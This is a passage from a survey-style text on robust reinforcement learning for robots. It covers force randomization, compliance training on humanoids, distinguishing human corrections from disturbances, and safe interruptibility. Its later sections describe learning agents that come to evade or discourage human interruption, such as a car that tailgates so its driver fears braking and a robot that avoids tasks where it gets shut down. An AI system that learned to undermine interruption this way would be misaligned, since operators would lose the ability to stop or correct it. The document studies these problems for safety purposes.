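Later work has concentrated on adversaries that are too strong or badly chosen. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), Dong, Hsu and colleagues point out that a single adversary often settles on a tactic that is not the worst possible, and warn that training for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. If a helicopter controller's adversary can set physically impossible conditions, preparing for them will make the controller perform worse in ordinary weather. Dong and colleagues train a group of adversaries and maximise the average reward against the few most damaging ones.

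Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change what the adversary is paid for. Their method, CoDRA, uses the ratio

*J* = E[Σ *γ*ᵏ*c*] / E[Σ *γ*ᵏ*w*²],

where *c* is the controller's cost at each step, *w* is the adversary's force and *γ* is now a discount factor slightly below 1. The controller tries to lower *J* and the adversary to raise it. If the adversary pushes 10% harder, the denominator grows by 21%, so it gains only if the cost grows by more than that. This discourages it from winning by brute force. The ratio resembles the one that H-infinity control limits, but Lee and Lee stress that it carries no such guarantee, because it measures the effect of one learned adversary and not of every possible disturbance.

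The experiments compared seven training methods, with twenty training runs for each. In the harder of two tasks, a cart had to balance two linked poles while a constant sideways force, which was not part of training, acted on the upper one. At a force of 4 (in the simulator's units), the poles fell in 8% of trials with CoDRA's controllers and in 54% to 100% with those from the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond what the adversary could apply in training, they fell in 78% of trials with CoDRA's controllers, still the lowest rate. Training with random forces did better than most of the alternatives at small forces but did not match CoDRA.

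The easier task, with a single pole, gave a different ranking. Lower costs are better:

| Training method | No force | Force of 6 | Least favourable masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization (masses) | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Adversarial forces (Pinto and colleagues) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial takeovers (Tessler and colleagues) | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
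| Adversarial mixing (Tessler and colleagues) | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Ordinary training did about as well as training with adversarial forces here, and the takeover method again struggled with a single pole. The table also suggests that the equivalence between modelling errors and forces has practical limits. The controller trained with random forces did worst when the masses changed, while the one trained with randomized masses did worst under a steady force. A policy that is robust to one kind of change isn't necessarily robust to another, so whether it withstands a person's steady push depends on which disturbances its designers included in training.

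### How a policy detects a push

Most humanoids have no force sensors over their bodies, but they can infer outside forces from their joints. The motor at each joint behaves like a spring between the commanded angle and the measured one. If its stiffness is 100 N·m per radian and the joint rests 0.05 radians short of the command, the motor is exerting 5 N·m. If the weight of the arm accounts for 3 N·m of this, something else accounts for the other 2. *HumanX* (2026) makes the general argument from the robot's equation of motion, which determines the outside force once the other terms are known. Those terms include accelerations, which the robot does not measure but can estimate from a few successive readings of joint speed.

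A policy can make this inference only if it receives its own recent commands. *Blind Dexterity* (Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues, 2026) trained walking policies with and without these commands, then gave each simulated robot the same sudden shove. A robot with no tilt sensor recovered if its policy received the previous command, but not otherwise. The difference was smaller over many trials, with 90.4% of robots staying up when they had the previous command and 89.1% when they didn't. The robots without it also followed their speed commands less accurately.

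Their other tasks show how much information these readings contain. In one, a robot without cameras had to trap a football placed at random near its foot. The policy learned to sweep the foot around until it touched the ball. A separate network then used a tenth of a second of joint readings to locate the ball to within about 2 cm. Bhatt and colleagues note that different contacts can produce similar patterns. For example, a force of 30 N applied 10 cm from a joint produces the same torque as 10 N at 30 cm. Still, the policy trapped the ball in about 93% of trials. It learned to find the ball because its reward depended on the ball's position. A walking policy, however, earns the same reward whether a hand or a swinging door knocked it, so its training does not favour telling them apart.

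Some designers train a network to estimate the force explicitly. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), the simulator applies random forces of up to 50 N, a limit later lowered to 20 N to make the policy more sensitive to gentle contact. One network learns to estimate the force from past readings, and training penalises the squared error of its estimate.

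Lyu and colleagues derive their estimate from physics instead of learning it. Their method, ADAPT, compares the robot's momentum with the momentum its motors should have produced. For a frictionless arm that starts at rest, with momentum *p* = *mv*, the estimate *d̂* of the outside force is

*d̂* = *k*(*p* − ∫(*u* + *d̂*) *dt*).

The integral is the momentum that the motor and the estimated force together would have given the arm. If the arm's actual momentum is lower, *d̂* falls, and if it is higher, *d̂* rises. Differentiating gives *d̂*′ = *k*(*d* − *d̂*), so the estimate approaches the true force at a rate set by *k*. Using momentum avoids calculating accelerations from noisy measurements. On the real robot, *k* is 3 per second, so the estimate takes about 0.8 seconds to reach 90% of a sudden push, and a smoothing filter delays it further.

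The full version estimates 35 numbers, six for the body as a whole and one for each of the 29 joints, and the policy receives them along with its usual readings. Lyu and colleagues compared it with a policy trained the same way without the estimate. After training with forces of up to 40 N, the policy with the estimate kept closer to its commanded speed and direction in simulation, even under a 60 N pull on the torso. On the real robot, they tested both policies with a 4 kg weight in one hand, a load outside the training. With the estimate, the robot leaned away from the weight to compensate, while without it the robot sagged towards the weight. The robot with the estimate also resisted more strongly when an operator pulled on it.

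Lyu and colleagues define the estimate as a combination of payloads, contact with the surroundings, human interaction and errors in the robot model, such as joint friction. The total disturbance in active disturbance rejection control lumps effects together in the same way, but here a learned policy determines the response. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the lumping can make the policy somewhat conservative.

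A policy with information about an outside force does not have to resist it. Lyu and colleagues suggest penalising the estimated disturbance at the hands, which could teach a robot to yield when its hands are pushed. In *Ctrl-F* (2026), the policy receives a force command as well as a motion to copy. An outside force alone moves the arm away from its posture. When the user adds a matching force command, the policy counteracts the force and the arm returns.

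### Does robustness require a model of the source?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a stronger result than the good regulator theorem, which gives no reason to expect a policy to model whatever pushes it. They consider an agent that knows how its environment has changed and still chooses nearly the best action, for a large set of changes covering every variable in the environment. An observer can use such an agent's choices alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that influence its success, and the model becomes exact as the choices become optimal. People who push a robot influence its success, so an agent that adapted this well to changes in why people push would need to have learned something about what leads them to do it. Force randomization, however, varies only the force on the robot's body. The simulator contains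 no operator whose reasons could change, so the theorem doesn't imply that the policy has learned about one. The original proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's actions do not affect its success by changing the environment, which excludes walking. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which actions do have such effects. Even with this extension, a policy that withstands every force in its training may need a good model of how a force tips its body over but no model of the person applying it.

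## Do robots trained to withstand pushes also resist people?

The most informative tests of whether force randomization makes a robot harder for a person to move change only the forces in the simulator or only the reward. In most of them, adding forces without changing the reward makes the robot stiffer. Rewarding the robot for giving way makes it much softer, but it usually goes back to its old task when the force stops.

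### The same pulls under two rewards

The CompliantBot experiments, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, compare three versions of a controller for the Unitree G1 robot. The baseline learned to copy recorded motions in the usual way. The pull-trained version had the same reward, but virtual springs pulled on the robot's body during training. The yielding version, CompliantBot itself, trained with the same springs and also earned reward for keeping the force on the robot's body low.

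In each test, the simulated robot copied a motion for ten seconds, and a steady horizontal pull acted on one part of its body for three of those seconds. Two forces (5 and 10 N), seven body parts, eight directions and two starting points in the motion made 224 trials per policy. The team measured how far the pulled part had moved by the last second of the pull, compared with the same policy's motion without a pull. The part moved 9.96 cm with the baseline, 6.80 cm with the pull-trained version and 18.75 cm with the yielding version. The baseline and the pull-trained version had the same reward, so the difference between them comes from the pulls added in training.

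Other tests replaced the steady pull with a spring, or the recorded motion with a command to walk forward at 0.5 m/s. The table gives the average movement in the direction of the pull:

| Test | Baseline | Pull-trained | Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying motions, steady pull of 5 or 10 N | 9.96 cm | 6.80 cm | 18.75 cm |
| Copying motions, spring of 20 N/m | 2.54 cm | 1.57 cm | 10.25 cm |
| Copying motions, spring of 50 N/m | 0.86 cm | 0.39 cm | 9.48 cm |
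| Walking, steady pull of 5 N | 13.75 cm | 9.85 cm | 17.62 cm |
| Walking, steady pull of 10 N | 27.10 cm | 20.03 cm | 39.38 cm |
| Walking, spring of 20 N/m | 14.82 cm | 16.90 cm | 19.78 cm |

Li and colleagues also tested the motion-copying policies after every 1,000 rounds of training. The baseline and the pull-trained version generally moved less the longer they trained, and in the later rounds the pull-trained version moved least. So practice at accurate tracking seems to teach some resistance by itself, and the pulls add to it.

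The last row of the table is an exception. Against a spring, the pull-trained walker moved farther than the baseline, yet the spring pulled on it harder, with an average force of 14.37 N against 13.49 N. If the robot had only given way more, the force should have been lower. The test setup probably explains the result. One end of the spring stayed fixed while the robot walked on, and the distances in the table count only movement in the spring's original direction, which was sideways. A robot that ignored the spring and kept walking at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.5 m in three seconds, stretching the spring by about 75 cm on average, for a load of about 15 N. The pull-trained robot's load was close to that, so it seems to have drifted sideways while it kept walking. The yielding version's load was only 10.28 N.

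The motion-copying figures come from only two training runs per method. The walking figures come from repeated tests of fixed policies, so they don't measure how much retraining would change the result. The distances include leaning and stepping as well as arm movement. An average pull of 7.5 N that moves the baseline by 10 cm implies a stiffness of roughly 75 N/m, far below what other teams have measured at the hands of the same type of robot. Such figures are better for comparing policies within an experiment than between experiments.

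### Other comparisons on humanoids

Margolis and colleagues had made a related comparison in October 2025. Their stiff controller, at about 550 N/m, met the same forces in training as their SoftMimic policy but earned reward only for accurate tracking. Its arms were probably even stiffer than that figure suggests, because the robot tended to shuffle its feet when pulled, and the measurement counted the shuffling as giving way. The experiment shows that exposure to the forces did not make the controller soft. It can't show that the forces made it stiffer, because it did not include a controller trained without them.

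*CEER2* used this effect deliberately to create a stiff controller as a foundation for softer behaviour. It applied forces to the robot's upper body during training and left the motion targets unchanged. The resulting controller had a median stiffness of 621 N/m at the hands, compared with 192 N/m for SONIC, a general motion-tracking policy. However, raising the maximum training force from 30 N to 60 N lowered the median to about 407 N/m and made tracking less accurate. The simple arm from earlier can't reproduce this drop, because its best stiffness always rises with the strength of the pushes. Unlike that arm, a humanoid can run out of motor torque or lose its balance.

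Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, tested the effect of hand-force training on a real G1. They trained two policies with the same reward and the same random shoves to the body, but trained one of them with random forces of up to 20 N at the hands as well. They then commanded the robot to hold its right arm still and hung weights from the hand. Without hand-force training, a 3 kg weight moved the elbow by 13.3° and a 4 kg weight, which pulls with about 39 N, moved it by 15.5°. With hand-force training, the elbow moved by 3.0° and 6.6°. The policy with this training could also hold 5 and 6 kg steadily.

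There was only one run per policy, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. The two policies followed motions about equally well in simulation when nothing was pulling on them, so an operator who checked only tracking accuracy would not have known that one was much harder to move.

In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) include "human intervention" among the things that should not destabilise a humanoid. This is reasonable, because a robot that falls over when someone touches it is dangerous. But their training also teaches the arms to stay on their commanded path. With a simulated force of 50 N on each hand, the average error in the upper-body joints was 1.36 radians (78°) without force training and 0.46 radians (26°) with it. Keeping the robot upright would not require the arms to resist this firmly.

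In November 2025, *GentleHumanoid* reported a test in which an experimenter pulled by hand on the wrist of a standing G1, using a handheld force gauge. The peak force needed to move the wrist was 51.14 N for a policy trained with forces of up to 30 N at the hands, and 24.59 N for a policy trained without forces. With both policies, the torso shifted instead of the arm, and the robot often lost its balance. A policy trained for compliance and set to a limit of 10 N gave way at about 10 N in several postures. The paper gives only one peak for each of the first two policies, so it's hard to know how much the readings would vary.

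In a simulated hug, the two stiff policies ranked in the opposite order. An outside force pulled the robot's arms out of their hugging posture, imitating a person trying to break free. The force at the hand settled above 20 N for the policy trained without forces, but only exceeded 13 N for the one trained with strong forces. The compliant policy again stayed near 10 N. When the real robot hugged a mannequin, the policy trained without forces also produced the highest local pressures. The wrist and hug tests differ in posture and in what they measure, so the hug result doesn't invalidate the wrist result, but it means that force training will not make a robot stiffer in every situation.

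Stiffness can also spoil cooperation. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CHIP*, had two G1 robots work together to lift four objects, with five attempts at each. The robots succeeded in 5% of attempts with a stiff controller trained to resist forces, 40% with one trained without forces and 80% with a compliant one. The stiff robots pressed so hard from both sides that the object slipped. Both partners were robots, but a person carrying a box with a stiff robot would probably have similar trouble.

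### People as adversaries

In most of these tests, nobody was trying to make the robot fail. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment in which the experimenters asked 25 people to do so, without telling them that the robot was learning from their actions. Each participant worked with one of five objects. A simulated Baxter robot picked up the object, and the participant used a keyboard to pull it away in one of six directions, with a force fixed in advance.

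The robot's reward was 0 if it failed to pick up the object, 1 if it kept hold of it, and 1 − *α* if the participant snatched it away, where the constant *α* was the penalty for a successful snatch. Training lasted about ten minutes per participant. The robot learned where to grip an object, and at what angle, so that a pull was less likely to dislodge it, but it did not learn to pull back during a snatch.

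The researchers then tested each trained robot with 50 grasps, applying a random pull after each successful one. The table shows how often the robot ended up still holding the object:

| Object | Trained against a person (average of five) | Trained against a simulated adversary | Trained with no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40% | 38% | 4% |
| T-shape | 47% | 54% | 34% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
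| Round nut | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Stick | 67% | 54% | 18% |

Training against people worked significantly better than training with no adversary, but the benefit depended heavily on the object. It was greatest for the bottle and the stick, which the robot could easily lift with an insecure grip, so a robot training alone could succeed without learning a better one. The half-nut and the round nut were easy to grip securely by their curved parts, so an adversary made little difference.

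Duan and colleagues expected people to be better opponents than the simulated adversary, because people can see an object's shape and know roughly how it will move. They found no significant difference, but with only five participants per object, they could easily have missed a modest one. At least one participant also ignored the instructions and started helping the robot, avoiding the pulls that seemed hardest for it to withstand.

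Still, a person and a program unsurprisingly had similar effects, because the reward recorded only whether the object stayed in the gripper. The reward would have dropped by the same *α* if a parent had taken a knife away from the robot. The participants pulled on purpose, and some changed tactics when the robot's grip improved, but the robot could learn from them only how to keep hold of the object.

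### Why exposure to force teaches resistance

The likely common cause is the way these rewards score movement. In the experiments of Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, one part of the reward depends on the distance *e*, in metres, between the robot's base and the place where the recorded motion puts it:

reward = exp(−*e*²/0.3²).

This reward is 1 when the base is exactly in place, 0.89 when it is 10 cm away and 0.37 when it is 30 cm away. A robot that is 30 cm out of place loses the same amount of reward whether it stumbled or someone dragged it away from a hot stove.

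Without outside forces, a well-trained policy rarely ends up 30 cm from its target, so it has little chance to learn how to return. Random pulls repeatedly move it that far away, and training reinforces the actions that bring it back. Margolis and colleagues therefore say that combining tracking rewards with random pushes encourages a policy to be as stiff as possible.

Many training programs add a harsher penalty: they end the trial when the robot strays too far from its target. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used such a rule. With later rewards discounted as in CompliantBot, future rewards total up to 100 times the reward for a single step. A policy that lets a pull drag the robot past the limit loses all of them. Margolis and colleagues had to relax a similar rule in one of their experiments because it would have ended trials in which the robot yielded correctly.

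They also found that a policy doesn't easily learn to yield on its own, even when part of the reward favours it. Before the policy has learned to yield well, small attempts reduce its rewards for posture and accuracy and lower its total score, so training tends to settle on stiff behaviour.

### Rewarding a robot for giving way

Compliance training changes what counts as an error. Most methods borrow the spring-like behaviour of impedance control. Margolis and colleagues use the target

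*x*\* = *r* + *F*/*K*,

where *F* is the outside force and *K* the stiffness the user has asked for. This is where the spring-like arm came to rest under a steady push, so the robot now loses reward for staying at *r*. Before training, a separate program works out how the rest of the body should move so that the robot keeps its balance and a natural posture. The policy still receives only the original motion, so it has to infer the force from its joint readings.

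*GentleHumanoid* combines its driving and interaction forces in a full equation of motion for each point:

*M* × acceleration = *K*(*r* − *x*) + *D*(*v*ᵣ − *v*) + *F*.

Here *v* is the point's velocity, *v*ᵣ is its target's velocity, and *D* is a damping constant that prevents the point from bouncing. The training program calculates the motion this equation predicts and rewards the robot for matching it. It also caps the pull of the virtual spring and damper towards the target at a value between 5 and 15 N. According to *CEER2*, *K* equals this limit divided by 0.05 m. A limit of 10 N gives a stiffness of 200 N/m, and the spring reaches its limit when the hand is 5 cm from its target.

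With such a limit, the bystander who stopped the stiff arm would feel about 10 N however long she held on, instead of 150 N after three seconds. (On the real robot, the force sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N.)

Chen and colleagues get a similar result by changing the policy's input instead of the reward. Suppose a simulated force pulls the hand 10 N to the right and the desired stiffness is 50 N/m. The training program gives the policy a goal 20 cm to the left of the recorded motion, but rewards it for following the recorded motion. The policy therefore learns to let a 10 N pull move the hand 20 cm from any goal it is given. This way, the robot never has to imitate an artificially altered movement, which is especially hard to construct for fast actions such as running.

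Li and colleagues do without a target position. Their reward is

*w* × (task reward) + 2(1 − *w*) × (force reward) + other terms,

in which the force reward increases as the spring pulls less hard. Normally *w* is 1. During a pull, if the designers want as little force as possible, *w* drops to 0, so the robot earns nothing for accuracy until the pull ends. The other terms, which encourage smooth movement and discourage unwanted contacts, stay in force throughout. Designers can also ask for a higher force, which restores part of the task reward and makes the robot harder to move. In a demonstration on the real robot, stopping its walk took a stronger pull when they had done so.

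Designers can also limit stiffness directly. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) turns a maximum stiffness into a limit on how sharply the policy's output may change when its input changes. If a small displacement of the hand can cause only a small change in the joint commands, the policy can't push back hard against it. For heavier humanoids, *CompliantWBC* (2026) trains the policy together with a network that estimates outside forces, then adds a second policy to compensate for errors in the estimate.

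Yielding can make a robot less accurate even without any outside force. SoftMimic's average joint error while picking up a box was 5.0°, compared with 2.0° for the stiff controller, although the two were almost equal at walking. But yielding doesn't necessarily make a robot less stable. In the steady-pull tests of Li and colleagues, the yielding version completed 99.8% of trials and the baseline 97.5%, while a released SoftMimic policy yielded farthest but completed only 91%. During one simulated dance, the baseline resisted a spring at its wrist until the growing force pulled it over, while the yielding version moved with the spring and stayed on its feet.

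### After the person lets go

A person who wants to correct a robot usually cares about what it does afterwards. The compliance researchers mostly want the robot to resume its task. Li and colleagues measured how well it does this by comparing its error in following its motion during the five seconds after a steady pull ended with the error it would have had without the pull. The pull added an average of 0.58 mm of error for the baseline, 0.24 mm for the pull-trained version and 0.19 mm for the yielding version.

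All three policies therefore erased the effect of the pull almost completely. In this sense, the yielding policy rejected the disturbance at least as well as the two stiff ones, even though it let the pull move the robot nearly twice as far as the baseline did. Someone who wants the robot to do something else can hold it back with less effort if it is compliant, but she still has to keep holding it.

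How much a person gains by holding on to the robot depends on the task. When the robots in this experiment copied a recorded motion, the recording kept running during the pull. If a dangerous arm swing lasted from the third second to the fifth, a person who held the arm until the sixth would prevent the swing, because the robot would resume from the sixth second of the recording. A walking command has no such end point, so a robot heading for a staircase at 0.5 m/s would start towards it again whenever the person let go. When the team held one wrist of the real robot near a fixed point during a walk, the robot complied with the force but kept walking, turning to go around the held hand.

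Some designs let a push have a more lasting effect. *CEER2* offers a following mode in which the robot's target velocity is

*v*\* = *v*₀ + *F*/*B*,

where *v*₀ is the velocity it was commanded to have and *B* is a damping constant. With *B* = 60 N s/m, a 30 N pull adds 0.5 m/s. When the pull ends, the robot goes back to its commanded velocity but does not return to its old position. In simulated tests with pulls of 5 to 30 N, it moved by an average of 1.78 m in this mode and by 0.31 m in a resisting mode. This helped it carry a box with a person. However, an operator selects the mode, and the push has no influence on that choice.

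Chen and colleagues go a step further by letting a push move the target itself. At each step, the new target is

*g*ₜ = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*g*ₜ₋₁,

where *x* is the hand's actual position and *α* now sets how quickly the target follows it. If *α* is 0.1, the target moves a tenth of the way towards the hand at every step. Someone who holds the hand in a new place for long enough will find that it stays near there when she lets go, unless a new command arrives. Here a force on the robot's body really does change the reference.

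But it does so for every force. If the robot's hand rested against a wall, its target would move to the wall, and a heavy shopping bag would slowly drag the target towards the floor. A robot that accepts all displacements is no better at recognising a correction than one that rejects them all. To change its task only when a person intends it to, the robot would have to infer something about the person's objective from the push.

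### What was missing from the forces

Most of the forces in these experiments came from a simulator, and most of the rest came from hanging weights, elastic bands or researchers testing a robot's strength. The simulated pulls in the main comparisons lasted only a few seconds and were often 10 N or less. Nearly all the humanoid results are for one robot model, the Unitree G1.

In some demonstrations, people touch the robots. In *CoDance* (2026), a G1 robot danced with a human partner while keeping contact with both hands. It did not fall in any of three runs, the longest lasting 38.9 seconds, and it stayed within 10 cm of the intended distance 73% to 93% of the time. The forces came from a person, but the robot's task was to follow that person, and nobody was trying to stop it from doing something else.

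Even forces designed to resemble a person's guidance were not applied for the reasons a person would have. During some of its training, *GentleHumanoid* pulls the robot's arms towards postures from recordings of human movement, as if someone were repositioning them. The program picks these postures at random from those close to the robot's current one, regardless of whether the robot is about to make a mistake. Duan and colleagues did use people with a clear purpose, but it was to make the robot fail at a task that was presumably worth doing.

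None of these experiments therefore measured whether a robot accepts a correction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their policies have no explicit information about "the purpose of an interaction" and say that future work should examine which contacts a robot ought to resist. For a more direct test, researchers could give the robot a motion that ends with its arm sweeping a glass off a table and ask participants to prevent this by hand. They could then measure how much force that takes, whether the glass survives, and whether the arm moves toward the glass again after the participant lets go. Judging by the existing results, a pull-trained robot would usually take more effort to stop than a compliant one, but either might break the glass if the participant let go too early.

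## What makes an input a correction and not a disturbance?

To resist the wind and still accept corrections, a robot would have to tell them apart. Joint sensors don't measure a person's reasons, so designers need another criterion. The main candidates are where the input enters the control loop, who or what caused it and with what intention, whether it carries information about what the machine should be doing, and whether whoever gave it has the authority to change the task.

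### Four possible criteria

The easiest property to check is whether an input enters at the reference or at the plant. If a machine stands behind a fence and its operators use a control panel, its designers can treat every input from the panel as a correction and have the controller cancel everything else. This rule fails when the person correcting the machine has no access to the panel, like the bystander who grabbed the arm. It also fails when something other than a person changes the reference, as a wall can with the CHIP controller.

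*A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) sorts contacts by cause and intention. One neural network detects whether a person is touching a robot arm. A second uses the strength of the force over time to classify the touch as intentional or accidental. The researchers trained both on labelled recordings of people touching the arm. After an accidental contact, the arm moves away from the person. If someone intentionally pushes the end of the arm, the arm follows the push, because the researchers assume the person wants to correct the task. An intentional push elsewhere on the arm changes only its posture, and the task continues.

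This classification has some physical basis. *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features for Reliable Object Placing* (2020) reports that force rises faster in an unintended collision than in an intended contact. But a parent who lunges for the robot's arm may produce an equally sudden force, and the robot could misclassify her correction as an accident. Knowing that someone acted on purpose would not be enough either, because participants in Duan and colleagues' experiment deliberately pulled to make the robot fail.

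The next criterion is information, meaning what a push reveals about the task. Suppose people grab a robot's arm 60% of the time when it is about to spill a drink and 2% of the time when it is not. A grab then multiplies the odds of an impending spill by 30. A gust of wind is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The information in a push is probably the best reason for a robot to take it seriously, but inputs that nobody would call corrections can be just as informative. *Multimodal Contact Detection* describes a robot that sets down a glass by moving its arm until the torque passes a threshold, which indicates that the glass is on the surface. The robot uses the table's resistance to determine what to do next, and no person is involved. Some corrections, by contrast, carry little information. An emergency stop does not show what the machine should do instead, and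 a mistaken operator may push it towards something worse.

Requiring corrections to come from someone with authority would exclude pranksters and hackers. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, want a machine to be interruptible only by people who use a method its designers have specified, such as a red button or a digitally signed message. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats interruptibility as part of corrigibility, the property of an advanced agent that allows its creators to correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. Yudkowsky's phrase "what we see as" makes the creators' judgement decisive even when they are wrong.

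The bystander who saves a child has no such authority, and people who do have it can misuse it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a man in a self-driving car who brakes to teach the car behind him to drive dangerously. He is entitled to brake, and the other car's learning algorithm has no access to his motive.

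Many factories avoid having to distinguish corrections from disturbances. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that users typically set collaborative robots to stop at any detected collision, without further analysis, and describes this as too conservative. Stopping is a reasonable default when it is safe and causes little disruption. It would not suit a humanoid halfway down a staircase, and it doesn't settle what the robot should do when it starts again.

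### When different causes produce the same readings

Suppose that a gust of wind and a caretaker's hand each push a robot's shoulder with 10 N for two seconds, and that all its sensor readings are identical in the two cases. A policy *π* assigns probabilities to actions *a* on the basis of the history *h* of readings. If *h*(gust) = *h*(hand), then

*π*(*a* | *h*(gust)) = *π*(*a* | *h*(hand))

for every action. More training or a larger network can't change this, because any policy they produce is still a function of *h*. A policy that chooses at random may happen to respond differently on two occasions, but not because one of the pushes came from a person.

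Training can still find the best shared response. Let *q* be the probability that a push with these readings comes from the caretaker. If the penalty is 1 for yielding to a gust and 20 for resisting the caretaker, the average penalty is 1 − *q* for yielding and 20*q* for resisting. The robot should therefore yield whenever *q* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The designers chose the penalty of 20, and *q* depends on which pushes occur in training, so neither number comes from the readings. Force randomization includes no caretakers, so it effectively sets *q* to zero.

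The robot needs another source of information to respond differently to the two pushes. This could be an extra sensor, such as the external vision system that Lippi and colleagues used to follow the person's movements and find the point of contact. It could also be a separate channel that the wind can't operate, such as a button or a spoken command. Designers can also build in an assumption about how people behave, for example that they push slowly when they intend a correction. Such an assumption can help distinguish the pushes if their sensor readings differ at least slightly. If the readings are identical, both pushes get the same response, and the assumption can only determine what that response is.

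Two causes that look alike at first may differ over time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, includes one in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two boxes. A friend, a foe or chance decides which box contains the reward. The friend predicts the agent's choice from its earlier ones and puts the reward there, while the foe puts it in the box the agent is least likely to choose. The agent can learn almost nothing from a single empty box, but if it keeps choosing the same box, it will find the reward nearly every time with the friend, about half the time with chance and hardly ever with the foe. Similarly, a robot might notice over several minutes that a force appears only when it approaches the stairs, but this doesn't help a person who has to stop it on the first approach.

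El Mhamdi and colleagues prove a version of the argument for learning. Two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Neither observes the other's choice. B currently prefers 1 and plays 0 only when it explores, which it does by choosing at random with probability *ε*. An operator also interrupts B with probability *θ* and makes it play 1. When A plays 0, its chance of a reward is therefore

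(*ε*/2)(1 − *θ*).

With *ε* = 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 5% if the operator interrupts half the time. A's estimate of the value of 0 therefore depends on how often the operator interrupts B, but to A the difference looks like randomness in the environment.

The paper offers two solutions. If every agent observes all the actions, which amounts to having an extra sensor, it can attribute the reward to the right pair of choices. If not, each agent can receive a signal when an interruption has occurred, which amounts to a separate channel, and leave that step out of its learning.

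### Interruptions that a machine should obey but not learn from

Even if a robot recognises an interruption, its designers may not want it to draw conclusions from the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. An attempt to carry in a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors and sort. The reward was right for the job, and the operator only wanted to protect the robot from the rain.

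Their solution moves the interruption from the environment into the robot's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the robot switches to a separate interruption policy *π*₀, which might make it walk inside by itself. The executed policy is

*θI* *π*₀ + (1 − *θI*) *π*,

where *I* is 1 if the button is down and 0 otherwise, and *θ* is the probability that the robot obeys. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the robot had decided to go inside.

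Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions of this kind do not stop it from eventually learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, has this property. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, needs a small change to have it. They also prove that an idealised agent that no computer could run can have it in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

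The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so *θ* has to stay below 1 and approach it only gradually. One permitted schedule is *θ* = 1 − 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in the situation. With the stop button pressed, the robot would still have a 10% chance of ignoring it on the hundredth visit and a 1% chance on the ten-thousandth, which few safety engineers would accept on a heavy machine.

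A supervisor can impose some absolute restrictions without preventing the agent from learning the best policy. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, considers a supervisor who blocks certain sequences of moves on a grid. If she forbids two moves to the right in a row, the agent can still try moving right from any square, because it can arrive there from another direction. But a rule that allows a move to the right only after two consecutive moves up stops the agent from ever trying it from the bottom two rows, so it may miss the best policy. Chen gives an exact condition that distinguishes the two kinds of rule, but checking it requires a known environment without randomness.

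Even if each machine is safely interruptible, a group of them may not be. In another example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, Adam often brakes his self-driving car by hand, and Bob's car follows on a narrow road. Braking slows both cars, and both get more reward for arriving quickly, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam's brake still works, but with Bob's car so close he doesn't dare to use it, even on snow.

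### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis from interruptions to any kind of action modification. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a discount factor *γ* and the probability of reaching each next state *s*′ from *s* after *a*. They then add one more function,

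*P*ₐ(*a* | *π*, *s*),

the probability that the machine executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is *π*. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary process, *P*ₐ(*a* | *π*, *s*) is simply *π*(*a* | *s*), since the machine does what the policy chose.

*P*ₐ can represent a supervisor who takes over, a rule that forbids certain actions, an adversary (as in the action-robust training of Tessler and colleagues), a defective motor, or the errors from compressing a neural network to fit on a small chip. It may depend on the whole policy, not only on the policy's choice in the current state, so it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act. The definition does not distinguish good modifications from bad ones. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal graph in which the agent's decision affects the next state only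 through a "potentially overridden decision". It adds that an agent will generally do worse if it ignores how the overriding works.

Q-learning ignores it all the same. The algorithm keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

*R* + *γ* max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

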